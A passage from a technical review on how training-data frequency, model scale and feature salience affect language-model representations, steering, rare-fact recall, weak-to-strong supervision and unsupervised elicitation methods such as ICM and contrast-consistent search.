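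The shape of the number line also depends on how researchers measure it. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models space numbers evenly or logarithmically, with large numbers crowded together. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both results can be right. Comparing distances across the whole scale shows a compressed curve, but short stretches of that curve are straight enough for a linear probe to recover the values, even when the compression is heavy.

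*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tests causation by changing the numbers in 10 billion tokens of training text. One version replaced every number with another drawn at random, preserving only each number's frequency. Models trained on this text still represented numbers with regular, repeating patterns. The frequencies rise and fall at regular intervals, presumably because people favor round numbers, and that was enough to produce the patterns.

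Other structure depended on more than frequency. A model's representations separated numbers by their remainders only when the training text preserved information about which numbers and words occur together. Even models that never saw more than one number in a training sequence learned more of this structure than older word-embedding methods did, so much of it must come from the surrounding words.

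### Changing the training text

For facts, the evidence above is correlational. Besides differing from stars in frequency, countries have familiar, mostly unambiguous names and appear in many kinds of text. Any of these differences, rather than frequency, could make a relation linear. Testing whether exposure is the cause requires changing the training text while keeping everything else the same.

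Nadkarni and colleagues identified facts that the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models first answered correctly at a certain early checkpoint. They then retrained each model from the previous checkpoint to that one with some documents replaced. Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that level only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which meant changing 17 to 44% of the text. Moving documents that mentioned both to an earlier point in training made the models learn the facts earlier.

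Training on text that mentions both names together is one cause of learning a fact, but other mentions contribute too. The edits covered only 150 to 500 training steps, so the models could also have learned from earlier documents that mentioned both. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether more exposure makes a fact's representation more linear.

Indirect evidence can shape how a model represents two words even when they never appear together. In the activations of language models, the months of the year form a circle, with December next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, reproduced this circle in word embeddings, much simpler models built only from counts of how often words occur near each other. The circle remained, in the right order, after they deleted every count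 of two months occurring near each other. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others, and these seasonal associations are enough to place the months. The count for a single pair of words may therefore partly reflect a much larger body of related text.

Ordinary text mentions a few countries constantly and most of them rarely. Chan and colleagues varied how even these mentions were. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with a small share of sentences that compared countries correctly. At first, the models tended to choose whichever country appeared more often in the training text. When the text mentioned all countries about equally, this tendency was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. However, to even out the mentions, the team had to select different passages, which also changed the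 topics in the text.

The closest test of whether frequency affects linear representation concerns toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. On average, linear probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The difference was larger among the best probes.

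The extra text also made toxicity easier to steer. Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text wrote more toxic continuations than the clean model, scoring 49.5 on a 100-point scale against the clean model's 41.4. With weak steering away from toxicity, it scored 16.3 and the clean model scored 36.3, while general text prediction worsened by almost the same amount in both. With more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. The slang, topics and style of 4chan posts also differ from those of filtered web text, so they became more frequent along with toxicity.

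Li and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are hard to isolate because they share directions with other concepts. A network that represents N concepts in M dimensions, with N larger than M, has to let some of their directions overlap. However it arranges them, the largest overlap between any two, measured as the absolute cosine similarity, is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, this minimum overlap between concept directions is 0.43. The team trained such networks on data in which some concepts were rarer than the rest. The rare concepts' directions overlapped more with other directions, and this overlap shrank as the team added examples of the rare concepts.

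With eight dimensions instead of four, the minimum would fall to 0.21. A wider network has more room to keep concepts apart, which might be why OLMo-7B needed fewer examples than OLMo-1B. Li and colleagues' experiments do not test that explanation, because they used only one toy network width and one language model size.

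## Rare facts, specialist fields and low-resource languages

Larger models correctly answer more questions about rare facts, as we would expect if wider networks have more room for rare concepts. Early studies found only a small improvement, however. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) groups together rare names, niche expertise and low-resource languages (those with little text online). Wrong answers in these areas look alike but can have different causes. The model may lack the knowledge, the prompt or steering vector may fail to bring it out, or a supervisor's labels may be too poor to indicate it.

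### Two early tests

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

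People who could read the background text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves. The team also removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. The retrained model had 30% less text overall, which could explain a little of the drop.

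On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives the requirement as 10¹⁵, so both figures are only rough estimates.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found an even flatter trend. Its PopQA test has 14,000 questions and measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

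These results are compatible, because a shallow upward line looks flat between models of similar size. Correct guesses also hide small improvements in knowledge, since a model can often infer someone's country from their name. GPT-3's prompt had no solved examples, while the smaller models' prompts had 15, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

### A curve for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested newer models by asking for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Software checked whether the papers existed and whether details such as authors and dates were right, and a language model judged their relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the resulting score, between 0 and 1, roughly followed

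quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is the same S-shaped function that reward models use. The formula explains about 60% of the variation. It implies that a topic with a tenth as many papers needs about twice the parameters for the same score, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2.

The table shows what the formula predicts for climate change, with 1.2 million papers, and for preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

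| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 33 trillion | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

As models grow, the gap between common and rare topics widens before it narrows. Adding parameters to a small model barely raises its score on rare topics. The older models may still have been too small to improve on PopQA's least popular questions, in which case their flat results don't rule out gains at larger scale.

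The last row is far outside the range of the data. The paper estimates that reaching that score would take 50 trillion parameters, although its printed coefficients give 33 trillion. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The task may explain part of that difference, since a request for ten references has few correct answers when a topic has only 32 papers. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they used the number of papers on a topic as a substitute for how often the topic appeared in that data.

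*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tests models on rare facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Each of its 1,094 questions has at least two documented answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. Between the 2- and 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, the share of failed responses fell from 81% to 8.5%, but the share that gave every documented answer rose only from 1.7% to 32%. The best of the 32 models tested reached 52%.

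Scale therefore helped much more with finding one answer than with finding them all. Models gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the less common account. Mother Teresa is famous, so this benchmark partly tests rare claims that compete with more common ones about well-known subjects.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated missing facts from facts that a model fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each one in two ways:

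1. To see whether a model had stored the fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.
2. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked, for example, where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band first played at that club. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

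The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Facts that were stored but not recalled became a larger share of the errors, and they made up as much as 40% of all facts when the models answered without reasoning first. Some of that increase follows from arithmetic, because when a model stores only 15% of the facts, at most 15% can be stored but not recalled.

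Even for a model as large as Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts were harder to recall than common ones when it had stored both. The model had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning before answering helped more with the rare facts and reduced the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

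The method makes recall look worse than storage because a fact counts as stored with one success out of two, but counts as recalled only with four out of four. That can't easily explain the difference between rare and popular facts, since both had to pass the same tests. However, even the less popular Wikipedia pages are probably better known than much of a specialist field, where more facts may not be stored at all.

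### Weak supervision in specialist fields

A specialist field can be common in pretraining text. Medicine, for example, has an enormous literature, but most people can't tell whether a diagnosis is right. To find out whether larger models are easier to supervise in such a field, researchers would have to train student models of several sizes on labels from a supervisor with little knowledge of the field. Such experiments seem scarce in medicine and law.

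*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) came fairly close to testing specialist knowledge, with eight datasets that included science questions. Models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters supervised students with 1.8, 4 and 7 billion, respectively. Average accuracy improved in each case, but by less for the larger pairs. This doesn't show that larger students are harder to supervise, because the larger supervisors were also more accurate, which left less room for gains.

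Students did better when they had better supervisors, and best when the researchers removed all the wrong labels. These results suggest that poor labels can limit a student even when it has the relevant knowledge, though they don't concern medicine or law.

In biology, *DC-W2S* (2026) uses weak supervision to train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer. To deal with poor-quality labels, it tries to select the most useful examples from a noisy set. It does not address how the benefit of supervision changes with the size of the student model.

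Theory gives some idea of when poor labels are good enough to train a stronger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which the weak model can learn, from hard ones, which it can't use. Suppose a trainee doctor recognizes a disease only by its rash. The trainee correctly labels patients who have both the rash and an unusual blood test, and from these cases a stronger student can learn what the blood test means and then diagnose patients without the rash. A rare disease may have too few patients with both signs for the student to learn this.

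*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, a student can learn from labels that look almost random if there are enough of them. But a rare subject lacks large numbers of relevant examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor should be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. A non-specialist who is confidently wrong about unusual cases would be a poor supervisor by this standard.

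### Steering sentiment in eleven languages

Languages offer a natural experiment, because the same concept can be common in one language's training text and rare in another's. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) tested this with sentiment in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations for positive and negative words. One version used only English words, and the other combined words from 11 languages.

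The models then continued neutral sentences, such as "He turned on the computer", while the researchers steered them towards positive or negative text. An attempt succeeded only if the output had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. The table gives the average success rate with the combined vector, as a percentage.

| Model | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
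|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.8 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7 | 23.4 | 5.9 |

Steering worked much worse in languages with less training text, but not always for the same reason. In Sundanese, Gemma's output had the intended sentiment 64% of the time but was in Sundanese only 46% of the time. In Icelandic, Qwen's output was in the right language 94% of the time but had the intended sentiment only 12% of the time.

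The languages also differ in ways other than data volume. The prompts and most of the word lists are translations from English, and the models split sentences in most other languages into more tokens. GPT-4.1, which judged the sentiment, had an average precision of 78% in Javanese and 97% in English when checked against human ratings.

### What a steering vector's norm shows

Laurent and colleagues compared the norms, or lengths, of vectors from English, German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese. The norm here measures the distance between the model's average activations for positive and negative words. Norms generally rose with a language's resource level. In Qwen, the norm peaked at about 1,150 for Chinese and stayed below 200 for Javanese. In Llama, it peaked at about 24 for Chinese and stayed below 5 for Javanese.

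A model can represent sentiment well even if the norm is small, because the norm doesn't measure how much the activations vary within each group of words. Averages only 2 units apart can separate the groups cleanly if individual words typically vary by 0.5, whereas groups with averages 10 units apart overlap heavily if words vary by 20.

A large norm does not guarantee control either. Qwen's norms were nearly 50 times Llama's, yet steering in English with the combined vector succeeded 45% of the time for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Within Llama, Chinese had the largest norm but a success rate of only 33%, compared with 37% for Indonesian. A researcher can also compensate for a small norm by multiplying the vector by a larger number before adding it.

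The study didn't directly test whether the norms it compared across languages affect control. Laurent and colleagues steered only with the English and combined vectors and changed only selected parts of the activations. Those parts had a much smaller norm, peaking at around 500 in Gemma, compared with over 10,000 for the full vector.

One experiment separated the effect of a steering vector's length from that of its direction. Steering Gemma in Hausa with the English vector worked 54.6% of the time. Rescaling that vector to the length of the combined one raised success to 56.1%, while the combined vector reached 58.9%. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant, but the combined vector produced the right sentiment significantly more often.

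The norm may be more useful for choosing a safe steering strength. Strong steering sometimes made the Javanese outputs meaningless, and Laurent and colleagues suggest that a strength chosen for English is too large for a language with a smaller norm. They tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether larger models are easier to steer.

### Idioms with and without their meaning

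*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects. In one test, the model got only the idiom and chose its figurative meaning from four options. In another, it also got the idiom's context and an English explanation of its meaning. Guessing would score 25%.

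| Model | Idiom only, high-resource | Idiom only, low-resource | Meaning given, high-resource | Meaning given, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 92.5 | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8 | 84.0 | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4 | 67.3 | 97.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.6 | 56.9 | 95.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 43.4 | 96.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.3 | 23.7 | 44.3 | 31.7 |

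When Gemma was given each idiom's meaning, its gap between high- and low-resource languages shrank from 29 points to 6. Most of its errors in low-resource languages therefore came from not producing the meaning on its own. An explanation helps whether the model never learned an idiom or failed to recall it, so the test can't distinguish the two. Qwen's low scores even when given the meaning must have another cause, such as trouble with the language or the answer format.

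The larger Llama model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one on low-resource idioms but far worse on high-resource ones when given only the idiom. It's unlikely to have learned fewer Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms than the smaller model, and it scored 96% when given the explanation too. The low score seems more likely to come from the prompt or answer format than from a lack of knowledge.

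In a different test, Gemini had to identify what an idiom meant in a passage that used it either figuratively or literally. In high-resource languages, it was right 99% of the time when the use was figurative but only 40% when it was literal. Gemini can surely interpret the ordinary words, so the context evidently did not lead it to the literal reading.

Almheiri and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B towards recall or reasoning. The average gains were largest in low-resource languages, but none exceeded 1.3 percentage points. They picked the best layer separately for each language and task, which would produce small gains even if steering only changed answers at random. Most of the low-resource languages had only about 100 idioms, so one more correct answer could raise a score by about one percentage point.

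### Telling the causes apart

A student model could score low after weak supervision because it lacks the knowledge, because the training didn't bring out knowledge it has stored, or because the labels were bad. To tell these apart, researchers could also train the student on correct labels and test whether it can complete the original passage about each fact, as Calderon and colleagues did. The table uses invented accuracies, with the student scoring 40% in every case and its supervisor 35%.

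| Main problem | Student, weak labels | Same model, correct labels | Same model, original passage | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | 40 | 42 | 44 | 71% |
| Labels and questions don't bring it out | 40 | 45 | 90 | 50% |
| The supervisor's labels are too poor | 40 | 85 | 90 | 10% |

If the model lacks the knowledge, correct labels for some facts won't teach it the others, and the passage won't help much either. The natural remedy would be more pretraining or access to reference material. If the passage helps but correct labels don't, the model has stored the facts and needs a better prompt, more time to reason or a different training method. If correct labels help a lot, the supervisor is the main problem.

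The performance gap recovered (PGR) is highest for the student model with the least knowledge, because its ceiling is barely above its supervisor's score. A high PGR on rare or specialist knowledge can therefore mean that the gap was small to begin with.

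## When another feature is more salient than the one wanted

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge and no supervisor's mistakes to copy, it can sort examples by a different property from the one its user had in mind. This is easiest to see in unsupervised elicitation, which tries to bring out what a model knows without outside labels. Because no labels rule out other properties, the result depends heavily on which property is most salient in the model.

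### Searching for labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabeled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. Each set of labels gets the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

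Here yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, and P is the probability that the model gives that label when its prompt contains the other claims and their labels. The sum measures how predictable the labels are, and α sets its weight. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same math problem. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could mark every claim as true, which would make the labels very easy to predict.

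There are far too many combinations to try them all, so ICM builds up the labels gradually:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it whichever label the model rates as more probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
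4. It keeps the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to claims it has already labeled, so it can correct early mistakes.

The score does not measure truth. Suppose a model could predict each label with 90% probability if the labels followed the statements' political leaning, but only 70% if they followed accuracy. Over 2,000 statements, the summed log probability would be higher for leaning by 2,000 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about 500. These small advantages add up to a large one, so a successful search would label the statements by leaning.

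### Where it works

The table gives the percentage of test examples that Llama models labeled correctly after learning from ICM's labels, reference labels or GPT-4o's labels. The math task used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the other tasks used a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Task | ICM | Reference | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
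| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

For Alpaca, each reference label is one crowdworker's choice, and each test label is the majority vote of four people. ICM's advantage on Alpaca suggests that preferences are not always hard to elicit from a pretrained model. On the blog task, which tested an ability in which models surpass people, five hired annotators were right only 60% of the time.

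The team also used ICM to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train a chat assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Claude 4 Opus's reward model gave the two assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on math and code.

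These successes may owe a lot to the choice of tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave Llama models a few examples with random labels, which contain no information about the right answers. On the first three tasks, this recovered 53 to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Using the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, recovered 83 to 100%. The models evidently needed little more than the kind of question and the form of the answer to apply the right concept. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, these datasets have no common feature more salient than the correct answer.

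They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% during the search and then fell to about 46%. As with early stopping on weak labels, a user would need correct labels to know when to stop.

### Larger models without labels

On TruthfulQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did moderately worse with ICM than with correct labels, while the 70-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both. We would expect this if truth became easier to single out with scale. However, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that ICM's consistency rule for this dataset groups answers by whether their correct labels match. If a model recognizes one answer in a group as obviously false, the rule can settle the labels of the others, and a larger model may recognize more such answers. This flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result, since removing the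 rule made ICM only moderately worse on this dataset.

Results for reward models were more mixed. Trained on 5,000 comparisons with ICM labels, a reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 69% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, and one based on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 79%. Training on human labels for the same comparisons gave slightly lower accuracy for Haiku but higher accuracy for Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The stronger model was more accurate than the weaker one without human supervision, but less accurate than it could be with good labels. The two models also belong to different generations, so they differ in more than size.

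### An unstated preference

ICM did no better than chance when the preferred poem was the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no information about this preference. A larger model would presumably have failed too, but a few correctly labeled pairs might have been enough to reveal the preference.

It is more worrying if a model uses the wrong property even after the prompt has named the right one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this with the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The team did not run ICM but used bootstrapped prompting, a much cheaper method that reuses the model's own predictions as solved examples. They also tried several linear probes:

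- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) completes each claim once with "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions opposite, confident scores.
- The PCA probe, named after principal component analysis, takes the differences between the activations for the two versions and uses the direction along which these differences vary most.
- The easy-to-hard probe learns from correct labels on an easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another, and then applies the same direction to the harder task.

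The two unsupervised probes have the same weakness as ICM. Almost any property that divides the claims into two clear groups can satisfy CCS, whether or not that property is truth.

### Professors, punctuation and tense

The first dataset consisted of math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The team added a cue to one of the two solutions at random, so the cue did not help identify the correct one. In the first version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution. In the second, the chosen solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In the third, it was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

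The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with the punctuation cue and within 2 points with the tense cue.

A fall of 10 points means more than it may seem to. If a method follows the cue on a fraction *f* of the problems and otherwise has its usual accuracy *a*, its new accuracy is

(1 − f) × a + f × 0.5

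because the cue is right half the time. If *a* is 80%, a fall to 70% means that the method follows the professor on a third of the problems. A method that was barely better than guessing to begin with has little accuracy to lose, so a small fall doesn't prove that it ignored the cue.

The professor is also an unusual distraction, because in ordinary text a professor's answer is good evidence. Without labels, a model could not learn that this professor was right only half the time. The team attributes the large effect to the salience of the professor's opinion, but part of it could come from a reasonable inference based on the model's pretraining text.

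### Political leaning and toxicity

In the other two datasets, the competing features occurred naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

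The statements may have been too hard for a small model to check, which would have made accuracy less salient. But if lack of knowledge were the only problem, the labels should have been close to random. Instead, they followed the statements' politics.

For Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the model was prompted to label comments for either toxicity or sexual explicitness. Even when the prompt was about explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Recognizing sexual language requires no specialist knowledge, so a lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation here.

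Someone without correct labels might not notice these failures, because labels based on political leaning would be confident and consistent with each other, the qualities that unsupervised methods look for. The team did not test finetuning or any weak-to-strong method, so its results do not show whether a weak supervisor's labels would have been enough to exclude the competing feature.

### Why easy examples and ensembles help only partly

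Easy labeled examples can rule out a competing feature only if that feature gives the wrong answer on some of them. A comparison of two numbers has no political leaning and includes no professor's opinion. A direction that responds to both truth and political leaning could therefore classify every comparison correctly and still misclassify statements in LIAR. Adding more easy datasets made little difference in preliminary experiments, and training one probe on both the CCS objective and the easy labels did not reliably solve the problem either.

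The ensembles combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading PCA directions. Perhaps at least one of them would track the wanted concept even if the most prominent one did not. The difficulty is deciding which probes to trust, and the team tried two ways:

- Consensus weighting adds probes one by one. If a new probe agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, its scores count as they are, and otherwise the method reverses them.
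- Easy-to-hard weighting favors probes that do well on the number comparisons. It measures this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, and makes a probe's weight proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one with 0.55.

Consensus among probes does not protect against a wrong feature that many of them partly track, because their agreement strengthens it. The easy-to-hard weights have the same weakness as a single easy-to-hard probe. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that the PCA ensemble avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but did not help on Civil Comments.

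The team also rescaled the probes so that none could dominate an ensemble just because its scores varied more. This lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor, so larger scores alone do not explain why the ensembles tracked the professor's opinion.

### A simple feature that beats a more reliable one

Experiments on much smaller networks, where researchers can control every feature, give some idea of why a network uses one feature over another. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether a network relies more on a reliable feature or an easy one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single layer can read directly. The last 16 contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two things is true), which a single layer can't compute.

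The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% to 100%, and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples for each setting. To see which feature each network relied on, they tested it on new examples in which only one feature still predicted the label.

The networks used the hard feature when the easy one was unreliable. But when the easy feature was 80% reliable, they already preferred it, even though the hard one would have been right more often. A probe could find the hard feature in a network's activations only when the network was using it. The easy feature was more accessible to a probe even before training, which matched the networks' later preference.

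Part of the problem may have been that the hard feature was difficult to learn at all from only 256 examples. But image networks in the same paper also favored one feature when two predicted the label perfectly. They represented color better than shape, and shape better than texture, which again matched what was readable before training. Preference models similarly relied on answer length at first.

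### Well learned but hardly visible

A pretrained language model has usually learned both competing features, so networks that compute both correctly are the more relevant case. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

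The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the activations each feature explained. *Representation biases*, a later review (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. The PCA probe in the Llama experiments finds the direction with the most variation, so in a network like this one it would pick out the easy feature, no matter how well the network had learned the hard one.

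Learning order explains part of the difference. Networks normally learn the easy feature first, and it keeps growing in the activations long after they have mastered it. In experiments where networks learned the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. The rest seems to arise because a complex feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its influence over more directions.

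A feature that explains little of the variation, and so has low salience for an unsupervised method, can still be easy to steer. Flipping the network's answer took a smaller push along the hard feature's direction than along the easy feature's.

The simpler feature isn't always the more salient one, either. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color first. With certain optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights), randomly switching off some units during training gave the harder feature a slight advantage.

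### Does frequency decide which feature wins?

Lampinen and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency. They trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rarer feature explained less of the variation than the equally difficult common one, even though the networks learned all four perfectly. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier because more examples contribute to learning them.

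Part of this result is arithmetic, however. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of the examples and shifts the activations by a distance *d*, the variation it produces is

p(1 − p) × d²

If a network separates a feature's two values by a distance d, the feature contributes a variance of 0.25d² when one value occurs in 50% of examples and 0.09d² when it occurs in 10%. The rarer feature would therefore explain about a third as much variation at the same separation. The experiment is good evidence that methods based on variation will overlook rare features, but weaker evidence that frequency changes how a network represents features.

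In the Llama experiments, how often a feature appears in text was a poor predictor of which feature the model used. Punctuation and verb tense occur in practically all text, yet neither had much effect. Professors' opinions on math problems are far rarer and had the largest effect. Similarly, "sun" is a common word, but ICM didn't label by it.

How often text connects a feature with the question might better predict which feature is more salient. Discussions of whether a claim is right often mention what an expert thinks, and rarely depend on the claim's tense. Arguments about whether political statements are true often divide along party lines. Such a pattern would be similar to the results for facts, where how often two names appear together predicted a linear map better than how often either appears alone. The explanation is a conjecture, because the team did not count anything in Llama's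 pretraining text. The experiments also did not match the competing features for difficulty, so political leaning may have been more salient than accuracy only because it is easier to recognize from the wording.

### Strength and rank

A concept's absolute strength is how well a model represents it, measured, for example, by the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels. Its rank is its position among all the properties that could be used to sort the same examples. Scale can increase a concept's strength without changing its rank, because competing concepts may get stronger too.

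In the earlier example, a model could predict labels based on leaning with 90% probability and labels based on accuracy with 70%. If a larger model raised these to 95% and 85%, accuracy would gain three times as many percentage points as leaning. But over 2,000 statements, the total log probability of the leaning labels would still be higher by about 220, so ICM's search would still favor them.

Rank matters much less when correct labels are available. If leaning is unrelated to accuracy, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten correct labels by luck. A stronger concept is then easier to learn from a few examples, whatever its rank. This may be why pointing improved with scale on many language tasks, where the labels contradicted most alternatives. Weak labels help less if the supervisor's mistakes follow the competing feature, because the labels then support both the right concept and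 the wrong one.

The competing-feature tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so they can't show whether the competition changes with size. In a separate test with the 70-billion-parameter version, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions. They report that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct. Political leaning could evidently still take the place of truth at that size, although the opinions had no correct answers.

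Canavan and colleagues compared both sizes on only one task, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC of 0.87 in the larger model and 0.67 in the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75 in either model. Scale therefore helped a method that had some correct labels, while the unsupervised methods stayed weak. The shortage of malicious examples was one reason, but these methods did poorly even with balanced examples. The team attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length.

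In Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, adding layers somewhat increased the difference between easy and hard features, while widening the layers had little effect. But those networks are tiny compared with language models and were trained on artificial data. Repeating the LIAR test on several sizes of one model family would be more informative, especially if the researchers also trained probes on correct labels for both leaning and accuracy. They could then see whether accuracy got stronger as the models got larger, and whether it ever overtook leaning.

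## Tasks on which larger models do worse

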